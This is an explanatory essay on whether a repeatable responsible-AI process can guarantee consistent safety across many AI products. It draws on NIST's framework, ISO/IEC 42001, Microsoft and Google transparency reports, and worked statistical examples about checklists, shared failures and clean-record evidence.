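# Can a fixed, repeatable responsible-AI process guarantee consistent safety across many products?

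## What is a responsible-AI process, and what would a guarantee of safety mean?

A responsible-AI process is the set of steps that an organisation requires its teams to take to manage the risks of an AI product. Details differ between companies, but teams typically work out what could go wrong, test for it, add safeguards, have somebody review the result, and keep monitoring the product after release. A process is repeatable if different teams can carry it out in the same way on different products. It is fixed if its steps and criteria are the same for every product and change only when the organisation formally revises them.

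Companies that release hundreds or thousands of AI products rely on such processes. Judging whether the same steps make every product about equally safe requires evidence about real products and reviewers. The answer also depends on what "consistent", "safe" and "guarantee" mean, and people use all three words loosely.

### From principles to required steps

The large technology companies started with principles. Microsoft set up an internal committee on responsible AI in 2017 and adopted six AI principles in 2018: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. Google also published its principles in 2018, according to *Responsible AI*, its post introducing its 2024 progress report. Such principles give engineers little help in deciding what to do on a given day, and Microsoft later explained that its product teams had needed concrete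 guidance on what the principles meant and how to uphold them.

Microsoft launched its rulebook, the Responsible AI Standard, internally in autumn 2019 and published a second version in June 2022. The standard breaks each principle into goals, and each goal into requirements, which are steps that teams must take (Microsoft, 2022). "Accountability", for example, becomes impact assessments, data governance and human oversight. Someone can then check whether a team has completed an impact assessment, which is a yes-or-no question. That is a different question from whether the team has been accountable, which is open to argument.

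Much of the shared vocabulary comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is voluntary guidance that divides the work into four functions. Governing means setting up policies, named responsibilities, training and an inventory of the organisation's AI systems. Mapping means establishing what a particular system is for, who will use it and whom it could hurt. Measuring means testing for the risks found in mapping and tracking them over time. Managing means acting on the results by adding safeguards, watching the system in operation and responding when something goes wrong. Microsoft's *Artificial Intelligence overview* and Google's progress report both use these four headings.

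NIST did not write a fixed process. In *AI RMF Core* (2023), the chapter on the four functions, NIST states that the actions are not a checklist and not necessarily an ordered set of steps, and it lets organisations choose among them. The text also changes. In December NIST (2026) released a draft successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, which keeps the same four functions. ("SI" is "super intelligence", the term that a September 2026 executive order directs NIST to use.) Any fixed process is therefore one that a company builds for itself by deciding on the exact steps, forms and pass marks.

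A company can also seek outside certification. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from late 2023, sets requirements for an "AI management system", which DQS, a certification body, describes as covering governance, risk management and continual improvement. The auditor certifies this system rather than any product, so the certificate gives customers some evidence of how the company is run but no direct evidence about a particular chatbot. AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* contrasts the standard, which is mainly about organisational practices and processes, with the European Union's AI Act, which targets individual AI systems and their safety as products. Two certified companies may also have different controls, because each selects from a list of 38, according to CyberSaint's *What is ISO 42001 Certification?*, a software vendor's guide.

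### One chatbot, from first idea to monitoring

In an invented example, a software company with several hundred AI products builds a chatbot for an electricity supplier. The chatbot answers household customers' questions about bills, sets up payment plans and explains what to do in a power cut. The company rents access to the underlying language model from another developer.

Before the project starts, the company already has a register of its AI products, an executive accountable for AI risk, and a written statement of how much risk it will accept. The chatbot team begins by filling in an impact assessment that covers intended use, likely users, foreseeable misuse, and possible problems with the rented model. It also asks a few colleagues to attack a prototype, a practice called red teaming. The resulting list of possible failures includes an invented discount, a reply that reveals one customer's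 account to another, and wrong advice about a power cut to somebody who runs a ventilator at home. According to NIST, the team should now know enough to make an initial decision about whether to go ahead.

The team goes ahead and runs 2,000 trial conversations, some ordinary and some hostile, and counts how often the answers depart from the supplier's documents. NIST asks for tests in conditions similar to those of deployment, for assessors who did not build the system, and for a record of any risk that the team will not or cannot measure. Suppose 40 conversations go wrong. The team restricts the chatbot to the supplier's documents, adds a filter for personal data, and writes a rule that hands the conversation to a human agent whenever a customer mentions medical equipment. On the second run, 3 conversations go wrong. The risk that remains after the safeguards is called the residual risk.

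A reviewer from outside the team then reads the file, compares the residual risk with the company's limit, and approves the release. The chatbot goes first to 2 per cent of customers and later to the rest. Staff read complaints and samples of conversations, and someone on call has the authority to switch it off. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) and Google's *Progress Report* (2026) describe similar but much more elaborate processes.

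"Safe" could describe the process, the product or the outcome. The file shows process compliance, meaning that the team carried out the process. The product is a chatbot that gave bad answers in 3 of 2,000 trial conversations. The outcome is what happens to the supplier's customers. The file is good evidence about the process and some evidence about the product, but it contains only a forecast of the outcome. NIST warns that measurements from a laboratory or controlled setting may differ from the risks that emerge in real use.

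### Three kinds of consistency

Procedural consistency means that every product goes through the same steps. Suppose the company builds a nearly identical chatbot for a second electricity supplier. Both teams complete the same assessment, run the same 2,000 conversations and send their files to review. One reviewer insists on the handover to a human agent, while the other accepts a line of warning text. The company has followed its procedure consistently but made different decisions about what is, for practical purposes, one product. Consistency of judgement, which the company lacks, means that similar products get similar decisions, whoever reviews them.

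One remedy is to set the criteria in advance. The UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023), a guide to the safety policies of companies building the most advanced models, recommends risk thresholds tied to specific, testable observations, so that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed one. Such agreement is a clear definition of consistent judgement. But the UK government adds that, because the science of AI evaluation is so young, no set of predefined tests is likely to detect every identified risk reliably enough. If a test misses a risk, the reviewers who rely on it will all reach the same wrong conclusion.

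Suppose now that both reviewers insist on the handover. The first supplier serves city flats where the power rarely fails. The second serves a rural region with older customers and winter storms, and its customers ask about power cuts ten times as often. Some of them write "my husband's breathing machine", which the handover rule does not catch. The steps and decisions were the same for both chatbots, but the second does far more harm. The other two kinds of consistency held, but there was no consistency of outcome, which means that products have similarly low rates of harm.

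To get equal outcomes, the company would probably have had to give the rural chatbot extra tests and a broader rule. This fits NIST's recommendation that risk management be most thorough where the risk is highest.

The words "similarly low" also matter, because products can be consistently unsafe. If every chatbot in the company's range used the handover rule that misses "breathing machine", and all had similar customers, they would fail in the same way, and their similar harm rates could be mistaken for safety. Speech-to-text products across the technology industry have shared a failure like this. An academic study from March 2020 found that they made nearly twice as many errors for some Black and African American speakers as for white speakers. Microsoft investigated and concluded that its own testing before release had not accounted well enough for the variety of people's speech.

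### Four claims, and which of them is a guarantee

Somebody who defends a responsible-AI process may be claiming any of these:

1. The process lowers average harm.
2. It narrows the differences between products.
3. It keeps every product below a stated level of harm.
4. It rules harm out.

The invented figures in the table help distinguish them. They show harmful replies per 100,000 conversations for five chatbots, first with no process and then under each of two alternative processes.

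| | Bot 1 | Bot 2 | Bot 3 | Bot 4 | Bot 5 | Average | Gap between best and worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No process | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 30 | 10 | 28 |
| Process A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 29 | 7 | 28 |
| Process B | 9 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 11 | 10 | 2 |

Process A cuts average harm by 30 per cent but leaves the gap between the chatbots unchanged. Process B closes nearly all of the gap but does not reduce average harm, and four of the five chatbots get worse. Evidence that a process lowers average harm is therefore not evidence that it reduces the differences between products, or vice versa. If the standard is a ceiling of 12 harmful replies per 100,000, Process B keeps all five chatbots under it and Process A does not. However, if all five chatbots are used equally, a company that simply wanted fewer people hurt would choose Process A.

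Five chatbots staying under a ceiling for a while does not yet make Process B a guarantee. A guarantee is an assurance that no product passing the process will exceed the stated level, including products that nobody has built yet. A single chatbot at 13 refutes it, whereas an average can still fall despite one bad product.

By this definition, only two claims count as guarantees: that harm stays below a set ceiling in every product, and that harm is ruled out entirely. Ruling harm out means setting the ceiling at zero, which NIST rejects as a working aim because not all incidents and failures are avoidable and trying to eliminate them all can waste scarce resources. The ceiling on every product is the version worth testing. Lower average harm and smaller differences between products are respectable claims, and may well be true where the guarantee is false, but they describe a tendency across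 many products.

A very high chance that each product is safe does not guarantee that the whole range is. Suppose each product has a 99.9 per cent chance of staying under its ceiling, independently of the others. If a company has 1,000 products, the chance that all of them stay under is about 37 per cent. The company can still offer a guarantee in the sense of a promise to pay if something goes wrong, but that does not determine how much harm there will be.

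### Safe from what, for whom, and up to what level?

A limit on harm is meaningless until someone specifies the type of harm, the use and the level. NIST's definition of safety, taken from an international standard, requires that a system not endanger human life, health, property or the environment "under defined conditions". Without those conditions, a claim of safety can't be tested. In its chapter on the four functions, NIST also asks organisations to demonstrate that a system's residual risk does not exceed their risk tolerance, the amount of risk they are prepared to bear. But NIST does not prescribe that tolerance. Two companies could follow the framework faithfully and both call their similar chatbots safe, even if one chatbot's harm rate were ten times the other's.

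The claim about the electricity chatbot needs to specify the harm, because success against one harm carries over poorly to another. A chatbot that never leaks an account number may still give dangerous advice in a storm. The claim also needs to specify the use, because the rural customers placed different demands on the same software than the city customers did. With the blanks filled in, the claim might read: in a year of ordinary use by this supplier's household customers, no more than one conversation in 100,000 will contain wrong power-cut advice to a person who depends on medical equipment.

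That claim could turn out to be false, which a guarantee requires. Its strictness also depends on which conversations the rate is measured over. With three million conversations a year, one in 100,000 allows 30 pieces of dangerous advice. If only one conversation in a hundred involves a person who depends on medical equipment, all 30 fall within 30,000 conversations, and the permitted rate for those customers is one in a thousand.

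## How does a large company apply one process to thousands of AI releases?

In the year to June 2026, Microsoft carried out pre-release reviews of nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features, or about ten every working day. The reviewer in the electricity example read one team's whole file, but a company that receives ten files a day can't give each one that much attention. Some releases also need less of it. For example, a tool that summarises meetings needs far less scrutiny than a chatbot that discusses chest pain. Microsoft and Google therefore put every release through the same opening steps, then use the findings to decide how much further work the team has to do.

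### Sorting the releases

Microsoft divides its AI technology into models, platform services (which developers use to build and run their own AI) and applications such as Copilot, its AI assistant. In each category, a team must first "know" the technology, which means working out what it can do and whether any planned use calls for extra assessment. The categories matter because one component can be used in many products. For example, the public uses MAI-Image-2, a model that turns text into pictures, through Bing Image Creator, while outside developers use it through Foundry, Microsoft's development platform. A team that builds the model into a new application needs to know which safeguards come with it and which ones the team must add.

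Next, an employee answers a small set of factual questions about the release, and software uses the answers to assign a risk level and a list of requirements. Microsoft does not publish the questions, but they might include whether the product can send emails on a user's behalf or whether children will use it. An engineer with no background in AI risk can answer questions like these without having to judge whether the product is high-risk, although two engineers might not give the same answers. Some requirements apply to everything in a category, while others apply only to particular scenarios, such as those involving agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks as well as answer questions.

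Microsoft revised the sorting rules during the year and added quality checks on the results. Sorting errors are hard to catch later because a risky release that the software assigns to the lighter route skips the tests most likely to expose the mistake.

The team then assesses its own product, starting from a central catalogue of several dozen risks, including security, privacy and psychological harm. It runs a baseline set of tests before and after adding safeguards and records the results in a shared tool. For most products, the team also does its own red teaming, and reviewers check that work before launch, according to Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), the company's answers to a voluntary OECD questionnaire.

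### Who tests the riskier products

Central teams test the technologies that Microsoft considers high-impact, such as its more capable general-purpose models. Much of this testing is automated. In its answers to the OECD, Microsoft describes a set-up in which one AI model plays a hostile user of the product and another grades each conversation according to instructions from human experts. Staff compare a sample of these grades with human ones and adjust the instructions where the two disagree. They then calculate how often the product failed.

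With this method, a company can put many products through the same test with little extra effort, which no team of human testers could do. But the scores are reliable only if the grading is. Microsoft's researchers found significant problems with using one model to grade another and with several common measures of red-teaming success, and the company acknowledges that such approaches can lead to unreliable conclusions about safety.

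The AI Red Team is a central group of specialists, independent of the product teams, who attack the most novel and highest-risk systems. It carried out more than 100 operations in 2025, about 50% more than the year before. Compared with nearly 2,500 reviews, that is roughly one operation for every 25 releases, though the two counts cover different twelve-month periods and one operation may not correspond to one release. Still, for most releases, the people who attack the product before launch are probably its builders or their close colleagues, rather than the independent assessors that NIST asks for.

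Microsoft also brings in outside organizations for some tests. Over the year it worked with ten firms that have general expertise in AI risk. For the most serious dangers, such as biological, chemical and cyber weapons, it used eight specialist firms and government institutes.

### Sensitive Uses

A release gets a deeper review, which Microsoft calls a Sensitive Uses review, if its foreseeable use or misuse could do any of the following:

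- affect somebody's legal status or life opportunities, as a system that decides who gets healthcare first might;
- cause significant physical or psychological injury, as a faulty safety alarm in a factory might;
- restrict human rights, as cameras with image recognition in public spaces might restrict the right to assemble.

The reviewers include engineers, lawyers, social scientists and security specialists. They work directly with the product team, then set requirements for that product that often go beyond the standard ones. Restricted uses are a separate category with specific limits or prohibitions.

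The Sensitive Uses team received more than 450 cases between July 2025 and June 2026, bringing the total since 2019 to more than 1,900. Over 30 per cent involved agents or similar systems, and nearly 30 per cent were products built for particular customers. Microsoft does not state how many of these cases are also among the 2,500 generative AI reviews. Even if all of them are, roughly four in five of those releases went ahead without a Sensitive Uses review.

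That proportion is not alarming in itself, since sorting is meant to spare ordinary products the full review. But the safety of most releases therefore depends on the routing questions, the standard requirements and the product team's own testing. A growing caseload also doesn't show that the deeper reviews are working. The review team received 396 cases in 2024, more than in 2023, but Microsoft told the OECD that it did not view rising numbers as a success in themselves. More cases could mean that product teams are better at spotting risky products, or that they are building more of them.

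### After release

Once a product is public, Microsoft relies on logs, automatic detection of attacks, user feedback and reports from outsiders. It has written incident playbooks on 13 topics so that security, product and legal staff follow the same procedure, and it rehearses the playbooks in exercises.

The Microsoft Security Response Center, which investigates reported problems, received over 11,000 submissions in 2025. More than 600 of them became full AI safety or security cases. Microsoft classified 28 per cent of the cases as "not a vulnerability", 21.3 per cent as disclosure of information and 13 per cent (about 80 cases) as "AI-derived harm". It warns that the case data are noisy and that the percentages show only the general direction.

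After release, a company can still investigate flaws that its earlier checks missed and estimate the damage. For example, outside researchers discovered that an attacker could use Copilot to open files without leaving a trace in the central audit log for Microsoft's office software. Microsoft searched more than 90 million entries in a second, more detailed set of logs, found no evidence that anybody had used the flaw to harm customers, and repaired the logging.

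Incident response is also the stage where Microsoft can most directly use one product's failure to protect others. When it confirms a problem in one AI service, it opens companion cases for other services that use similar models, so their teams can check for the same problem. Because thousands of releases are built on far fewer models, these checks may prevent more harm than fixing the original product.

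### Copilot Health, from idea to release

People ask more than 50 million health questions a day across Microsoft's consumer products. Copilot Health is a separate space within Copilot where users can ask health questions and connect their medical records and wearable data. Because it discusses symptoms with the public, it could clearly contribute to physical injury, and it went to a Sensitive Uses review.

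The product team worked with the Office of Responsible AI, which runs these reviews, and singled out two risks. Copilot Health might draw on poor sources, such as an unknown person's blog. It might also give an answer that is correct in general but wrong for the user, because the user left something out. Microsoft's example is a person who mentions calf pain but not a recent long-haul flight. Calf pain is usually harmless, but after a long flight it can be a sign of a blood clot.

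Clinical and safety experts helped the team design large-scale automatic tests of whether the product's answers were safe, accurate and helpful. More than 250 licensed clinicians from over two dozen countries, along with members of the public, rated the product's clarity, tone, helpfulness and safety. Red teamers looked for unusual situations in which the product might fail.

The safeguards closely match the two risks. To improve the sources, the team adopted a published framework from the US National Academy of Medicine for judging their credibility. It also added answer cards written by Harvard Health for more than 500 common conditions and treatments. To deal with missing information, it designed the chatbot to ask follow-up questions, such as how long a symptom has lasted.

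In May 2026 Microsoft released Copilot Health to selected US users aged 18 and over. It chose this group to match the people in its pre-release user research, which is sensible because tests on one population may not protect another. The product is also on Microsoft's list of systems with ISO/IEC 42001 certification, which covers how the company manages AI, not the medical advice itself.

This is a thorough account of what the team did. But Microsoft does not publish how many test conversations went wrong, how the clinicians scored the product, how much residual risk the reviewers accepted, or what has happened to users since May. Those numbers matter at this scale. If Copilot Health handled just 1 per cent of the 50 million daily questions and gave a dangerous answer to one in 100,000, it would give five dangerous answers a day.

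### What changes from product to product

Microsoft describes two other 2026 releases in similar detail. Copilot Cowork, an agent that does office tasks such as sending emails and scheduling meetings, also went through a Sensitive Uses review. MAI-Image-2 is the image-generation model mentioned above. Microsoft organises both accounts around the same steps as for Copilot Health: identifying the risks, measuring them, adding safeguards and releasing in stages. The table shows how much the contents of those steps differed.

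| | Copilot Health | Copilot Cowork | MAI-Image-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main risks | Poor sources; missing facts about the user | Attempts to bypass safeguards, including instructions hidden in outside content; harmful or inaccurate output | Explicit violence, nudity, danger to children |
| Main tests | Automatic tests; ratings by clinicians and the public; red teaming | Custom tests of resistance to attack and of staying on task | Manual review of over 2,000 images; central tests |
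| Main safeguards | Credible sources, Harvard Health cards, follow-up questions | User's permission before sending or changing content; no access beyond the user's own | Filtered training data; filters on requests and pictures |
| First release | Selected US adults | Customers in an early-access programme | Preview for developers; Bing Image Creator |
| Published test result | None | "A higher degree of resistance", without figures | "A very small number" of potentially harmful images |

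Microsoft's web page *Principles and approach* lists four more case studies based on the same framework. They include Fara-7B, a small model that operates a computer, and a feature that lets Copilot carry out tasks in a web browser.

So Microsoft mainly reuses an order of work and a set of headings across its products. People who know the product have to supply most of the content, including the crucial decision about which risks to look for. For example, nobody could have used the Cowork tests to discover that Copilot Health was failing to ask about a flight.

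The level of caution also varies between products. When the team working on MAI-Image-1, the previous picture model, found that it sometimes drew children when the user hadn't asked for them, they made the child-safety filter more sensitive, accepting that it would also block some harmless pictures. That seems reasonable for child safety, but a team applying the same strictness to medical questions might end up with a chatbot that refuses to discuss children's illnesses. A common process can't supply one setting that suits every product, but it can require each team to make this trade-off and write down its reasons.

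Microsoft's system offers a good deal of procedural consistency, in the sense used in the previous section. It is not strictly a fixed process, because the steps and criteria depend on the release. This variation is deliberate, and Microsoft says it aims to fit the requirements to each launch.

### Google's version

Google reviews models and applications separately. A forum at Google DeepMind, its main AI laboratory, approves model releases. Applications go through a company-wide launch system, central reviews by risk experts, and additional forums for particular kinds of application.

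The separation makes sense because some risks belong mostly to the model and others arise only in a product. Before releasing Gemini 3, a general-purpose model, Google tested whether it had reached "Critical Capability Levels". These are thresholds at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards, for example by helping with a cyberattack. Google also gave early access to outside testers, including the UK government's AI Security Institute.

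Passing those tests does not settle whether Gemini should be able to spend a user's money, so Google added safeguards specific to the version of its Chrome browser in which Gemini can act on websites. A second AI model can veto actions that don't fit the user's request, and the user must confirm payments, social media posts and the use of passwords.

Google's Content Adversarial Red Team completed over 350 exercises in 2025, covering text, audio, images, video and agents. This count can't be compared directly with Microsoft's 100 operations because the two teams have different jobs and neither company defines its unit, so an exercise might take an afternoon or a month.

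Google relies heavily on gradual release. Google's *G7 Hiroshama AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), its answers to the same OECD questionnaire, describes the usual sequence of release to employees, then to trusted outside testers, then to a small share of users. Google also expands country by country and language by language, and tests whether the safeguards still work before each expansion. Products for under-18s need additional tests and safeguards. Many products go through the same sequence, but the evidence it produces is specific to each one. A filter that works well in English may miss a threat in Thai, and a staged release gives the team a chance to discover this while few people are exposed.

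After launch, Google repeats earlier tests to check that a product still follows its policies. It also runs what it calls cross-product evaluations to see whether a known problem in one application has appeared in others. These evaluations resemble Microsoft's companion cases and are the part of Google's system most directly relevant to consistency across products.

### What neither company reports

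Neither company's 2026 report contains a rate of harm per release. Calculating one would require knowing how often each product harmed somebody and how often people used it. Microsoft's 600 cases provide neither number. They cover many products together and include reports that turned out not to be vulnerabilities. They also leave out unreported harm, such as when somebody follows bad advice from a health chatbot without ever learning that it was bad.

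The closest thing to an overall safety result is Microsoft's statement to the OECD about 2024. It said that none of that year's "incident-level events" came from an AI system malfunctioning or from ordinary, harmless use, and that all of them involved people deliberately misusing a product or trying to get around its security. This is mildly reassuring because it suggests that ordinary use did not cause a failure large enough to trigger the company's incident procedures. But a wrong answer to one customer would probably fall below that threshold, and so could thousands of wrong answers to different customers if nobody connected them.

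Microsoft analysed 37.5 million Copilot conversations, with identifying details removed, to study how people use the product, so a lack of usage data does not seem to be the main obstacle. Judging which conversations led to harm would be much harder, since the harm usually happens after the conversation ends. Microsoft could still publish an error rate for each major product, based on a regular sample, along with its method.

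Microsoft and Google also don't disclose how many launches their reviewers rejected, delayed or sent back for changes. Microsoft does block deployments in a restricted category, and the team behind one of its customer-service agents halts deployment if test scores fall below a set level. Google's model forum can approve releases, and so can presumably withhold approval.

A count of refused releases would be hard to interpret. If Microsoft refused only three of 2,500 releases, the reviewers might be too lenient, or teams might be fixing problems early and dropping their worst ideas before submitting them. The number of releases that reviewers required teams to change, and what those changes were, would better show whether the review alters products or mostly confirms decisions that teams have already made.

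Google does not report how many launches it reviewed. *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report* (Richardson and King, 2026), a post by two Google executives announcing the report, describes the company's approach as "fully embedded" in how it develops products and research. Outsiders can't check how complete the coverage is without knowing the total number of launches and how many went through each kind of review. Microsoft's figure of 2,500 has a similar weakness, since the company gives no total for AI releases of all kinds.

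Finally, neither company compares how safe its different products are, though a comparison would be the most direct evidence on whether one process makes many products about equally safe. Both probably have some of the necessary data. Google's cross-product evaluations must produce results for several applications at once, and Microsoft is developing shared tools that combine test results and incident data for its managers.

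Comparing the safety of different products would also be difficult, even for two in the same field. Before Copilot Health, Microsoft put another medical product through a Sensitive Uses review, Smart Impression, which drafts the summary of a radiologist's report. The team counted specific errors, such as a draft that mentioned a finding absent from the report or left out where in the body a finding was. By the end of a public trial, radiologists were accepting half of the drafts unchanged and almost three quarters with no more than minor edits. Those acceptance rates are only an indirect measure of safety, because a busy radiologist can approve a draft with a mistake in it. Copilot Health has no radiologist to approve its answers, and the person reading them is often the patient. To compare the two products, Microsoft would first have to choose a measure of harm that makes sense for both.

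## Why should a repeatable process make many products safer, and why is that not a guarantee?

Microsoft and Google publish no harm rates for individual products, so the case for a common process currently rests more on reasoning than on results. The reasoning is fairly strong. In outline:

1. Some teams know far less about AI risk than others, and required steps bring the weakest teams up to a minimum standard.
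2. Busy teams forget hazards that the company already knows about, and a shared list reminds them.
3. If every team uses the same process, a lesson from one product can protect all the others.
4. When every team has to take the same steps, a missing step is easy to spot.
5. Therefore, a company with a common process will release products that are safer on average, and closer together in safety, than if each team worked in its own way.

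Microsoft's *7 takeaways from a year of building generative AI responsibly*, a 2024 article built around the views of two executives, describes why one company adopted a shared process. When Microsoft began adding Copilot to one product after another, it wanted every release to meet "the same high bar" without having each team start from scratch. It began building shared tools and moved the evaluation and approval of releases to a central group.

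### Why common steps should help

Improving the weakest teams' safety work matters because a few products can cause most of the harm. In the earlier invented figures for five chatbots, one chatbot gave 60 per cent of the harmful replies. A team of doctors and engineers building a medical chatbot would probably test for dangerous advice without any rule. A team that has only built billing software might not think of it, so it gains most from a rule requiring the test. Training should help such teams too. More than 3,000 engineers attended Microsoft's workshops on how agents can go wrong and how attackers can exploit them.

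An engineer may know that chatbots can leak personal data and still forget to test for it in the week before a launch. Microsoft links its central catalogue of risks to a classification of AI flaws by type and severity. Staff who assess a product before launch and staff who handle incidents afterwards can therefore use the same names for the same problems, which makes it easier to apply lessons from an incident to the next team's assessment.

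A large company probably gains most from spreading lessons across its teams. Sarah Bird, Microsoft's chief product officer for responsible AI, described the aim as "getting it right once" and then reusing the lessons as much as possible. Suppose a safeguard takes 20 days to design and one day to install. If a hundred teams shared one design, they would spend 120 days in total instead of 2,100, and teams that could not have spared 20 days would also get the safeguard.

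Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) describes how the company turns lessons into policy. The Office of Responsible AI looks for policy gaps using reviews, red teaming, incidents and new laws. It drafts a policy with researchers, engineers and lawyers, while another team builds the tools and writes the technical instructions. Product teams then get the policy and tools together.

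To prepare for the European Union's ban on certain uses of AI, such as social scoring, which took effect in February 2025, Microsoft sent screening questions to its engineering teams through a central tool. Experts read the answers, followed up with individual teams, and left the questions in the tool for future products. With a common tool, a company can list the teams that haven't replied. If each team kept its own records, it would be much harder to tell whether a team had checked and found nothing or had never checked.

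Trials of standard safety steps in other industries are better evidence than a company's descriptions of its own programme. But the argument supports only a modest conclusion, that a company's products are safer with a common process than they would be without one. This requires only that the steps be better than what most teams would have done anyway.

### What a shared checklist catches and what it misses

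Suppose four teams at the software company each build a chatbot for a different electricity supplier. Each chatbot has 40 hazards that somebody in the company knows about and one that nobody has thought of. The unknown hazard comes from a new feature that lets the chatbots remember earlier conversations. In March, a customer tells one of the chatbots that nobody in her house uses medical equipment. In October, her father comes home from hospital with an oxygen machine, and the power fails. The chatbot relies on what she said in March and never passes her to a human agent.

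The invented figures below show what each team catches before release.

| | Team A | Team B | Team C | Team D | Average | Gap between best and worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known hazards caught, no checklist | 38 | 34 | 28 | 20 | 30 | 18 |
| Known hazards caught, shared checklist | 39 | 38 | 38 | 37 | 38 | 2 |
| Memory hazard caught, no checklist | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Memory hazard caught, shared checklist | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

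With the checklist, the four teams together miss 8 known hazards instead of 40, and the weakest team improves most, as the checklist's supporters hope. The memory hazard is in all four chatbots with or without the checklist, so its share of the hazards that the teams miss rises from one in eleven to one in three. As a checklist improves, a larger share of the remaining risk comes from hazards that are not on it, and every product may have the same ones.

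A sensible company would add memory to the list, but only once somebody noticed the problem. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), people use general-purpose AI so widely and for so many things that nobody can foresee and track all of its reliability problems. The remedies it describes include testing before release and recording incidents afterwards, so some hazards reach the list only after an incident.

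A company can also require people to search for hazards that are not yet on any list. Red teaming is partly such a search. In 2025 Microsoft started an Emerging Technologies programme to look for risks that its formal policies might not cover, and memory was one of its first subjects. Searching is an improvement on a list, but the company can't guarantee that the search will succeed. The result will depend heavily on who searches and what they try.

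### A stable process can keep producing defects

Factories encountered the difference between a good process and a good product about a century ago. In the 1920s Walter Shewhart, a physicist who worked for the Bell telephone system, invented the control chart. An inspector measures a sample from each batch and plots the result against an upper and a lower limit, usually three standard deviations either side of the average. A point outside the limits suggests a specific fault, such as a worn tool. If the points stay inside the limits and follow no pattern, the process is in "statistical control", which the standards organisation ASTM describes as a state in which the variation seems random and inherent to the process.

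Saying that a process is in control means only that it is predictable. Prins, in *NIST/SEMATECH Engineering Statistics Handbook Chapter 6*, explains that process control compares what is happening today with what happened before, to make sure that the process has not got worse. Capability is the process's ability to make products that are good enough. *Process Capability*, a textbook chapter, stresses that a process in statistical control will not necessarily produce units that meet the customer's specifications.

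Leavengood and Reeb's guide to quality control for wood-products companies uses the example of a firm that makes wooden handles. Customers care about the size of the handles, which the firm controls through the moisture in the wood. Such a firm could hold the moisture steady at the wrong level and consistently make handles of the wrong size. Similarly, a company that tests AI products controls test scores in the hope of controlling harm.

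Suppose staff check 2,000 of the electricity chatbot's conversations every week and find ten bad answers on average. With ordinary random variation, the control limits are roughly 1 and 19. Every week's count falls between them, so the chart shows a stable process and doesn't signal a problem. But the supplier will accept at most five bad answers in a weekly sample, and the chatbot will exceed that number in about 93 weeks out of 100.

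The statistician W. Edwards Deming, who did much to spread Shewhart's ideas, demonstrated this with a box of beads, a fifth of them red. Volunteers followed strict instructions to dip a paddle with 50 holes into the box, and each red bead counted as a defect. They drew about ten red beads each time. Deming praised the volunteers who drew few and scolded those who drew many, although they had no control over the number and only changing the mix of beads in the box could have lowered it.

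Better compliance with a responsible-AI process helps only if poor compliance is causing the harm. If teams already follow every step and the steps still miss one hazard in twenty, the company has to change the steps to catch more hazards, because stricter enforcement won't lower that rate.

The comparison with factories also makes AI companies look better than they should. A factory makes the same handle thousands of times, so it can learn its defect rate. According to SAS's *PROC CAPABILITY and General Statements*, a manual for statistical software, nobody can meaningfully estimate probabilities for a process that is not in statistical control. AI releases keep changing, and agents bring risks that earlier chatbots did not. A company can therefore repeat its steps perfectly while the rate of harm changes, and last year's rate may not predict next year's well.

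### What 2,500 clean releases would prove

Leave that problem aside for a moment and suppose that the failure rate is constant. As in the earlier calculation for 1,000 products, each release has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of failing, which here means causing serious harm. With 2,500 releases, about a year's worth at Microsoft, the chance that none of them does so is

0.999^2500 ≈ 0.082

or about 8 per cent. So a process that is right 99.9 per cent of the time has a 92 per cent chance of letting through at least one serious failure in a year, and on average it lets through 2.5. To have a 95 per cent chance of a clean year, the company would need to get the failure rate down to about one in 49,000 releases.

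If the company has a year without failures, that is weaker evidence that the process works than it might seem. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n releases without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians set this chance to 5 per cent and solve for p. When p is small, the answer is very close to 3/n, so they call this the rule of three.

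For 2,500 clean releases, the rule gives an upper bound of 0.12 per cent, which is higher than the 0.1 per cent in the example. So even after a year with no serious failures, the company can't rule out a failure rate at which it should expect three in the next year. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 49,000, it would need about 146,000 clean releases. At 2,500 a year, that would take 58 years, and by then its products would be very different.

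This calculation also assumes that the company finds out about every failure. If it learns of only half, the upper bound doubles to 0.24 per cent. The bound never reaches zero, however long the clean record gets. A count of past successes can support a claim that failures are rare, but a promise that no product will ever fail needs different evidence, such as a formal proof about each product.

### When products share a part

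Real releases do not fail independently. Many use the same models, filters and tests, partly because sharing spreads good safeguards efficiently. Suppose all 2,500 products rely on one filter, which has a 0.1 per cent chance of having a flaw that causes serious harm in every product. The expected number of failures is still 2.5, as before, but now either all 2,500 products fail or none do.

| | Products fail independently | All products share one filter |
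|---|---|---|
| Expected number of failures | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Chance of no failures | 8% | 99.9% |
| Chance of more than ten failures | About 1 in 16,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance that all 2,500 fail | Effectively zero | 1 in 1,000 |

A company with the shared filter will almost always have a clean record, so its process will seem to work perfectly. If its products failed independently, its managers would probably have two or three incidents to learn from each year.

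Sharing a filter can still be the right choice, because a central team of specialists will probably build a better one than 2,500 separate teams would. Suppose the shared filter is ten times less likely to have a serious flaw. The expected number of failures then falls by 90 per cent, from 2.5 to 0.25, but the chance of more than ten failures is 1 in 10,000, which is still slightly higher than with independent failures. Whether the lower average harm justifies the higher chance of a disaster depends on the type of harm. It clearly does for rude replies. It is less clear for advice that could kill somebody in a nationwide power cut, since emergency services might cope with a few cases but not with thousands at once.

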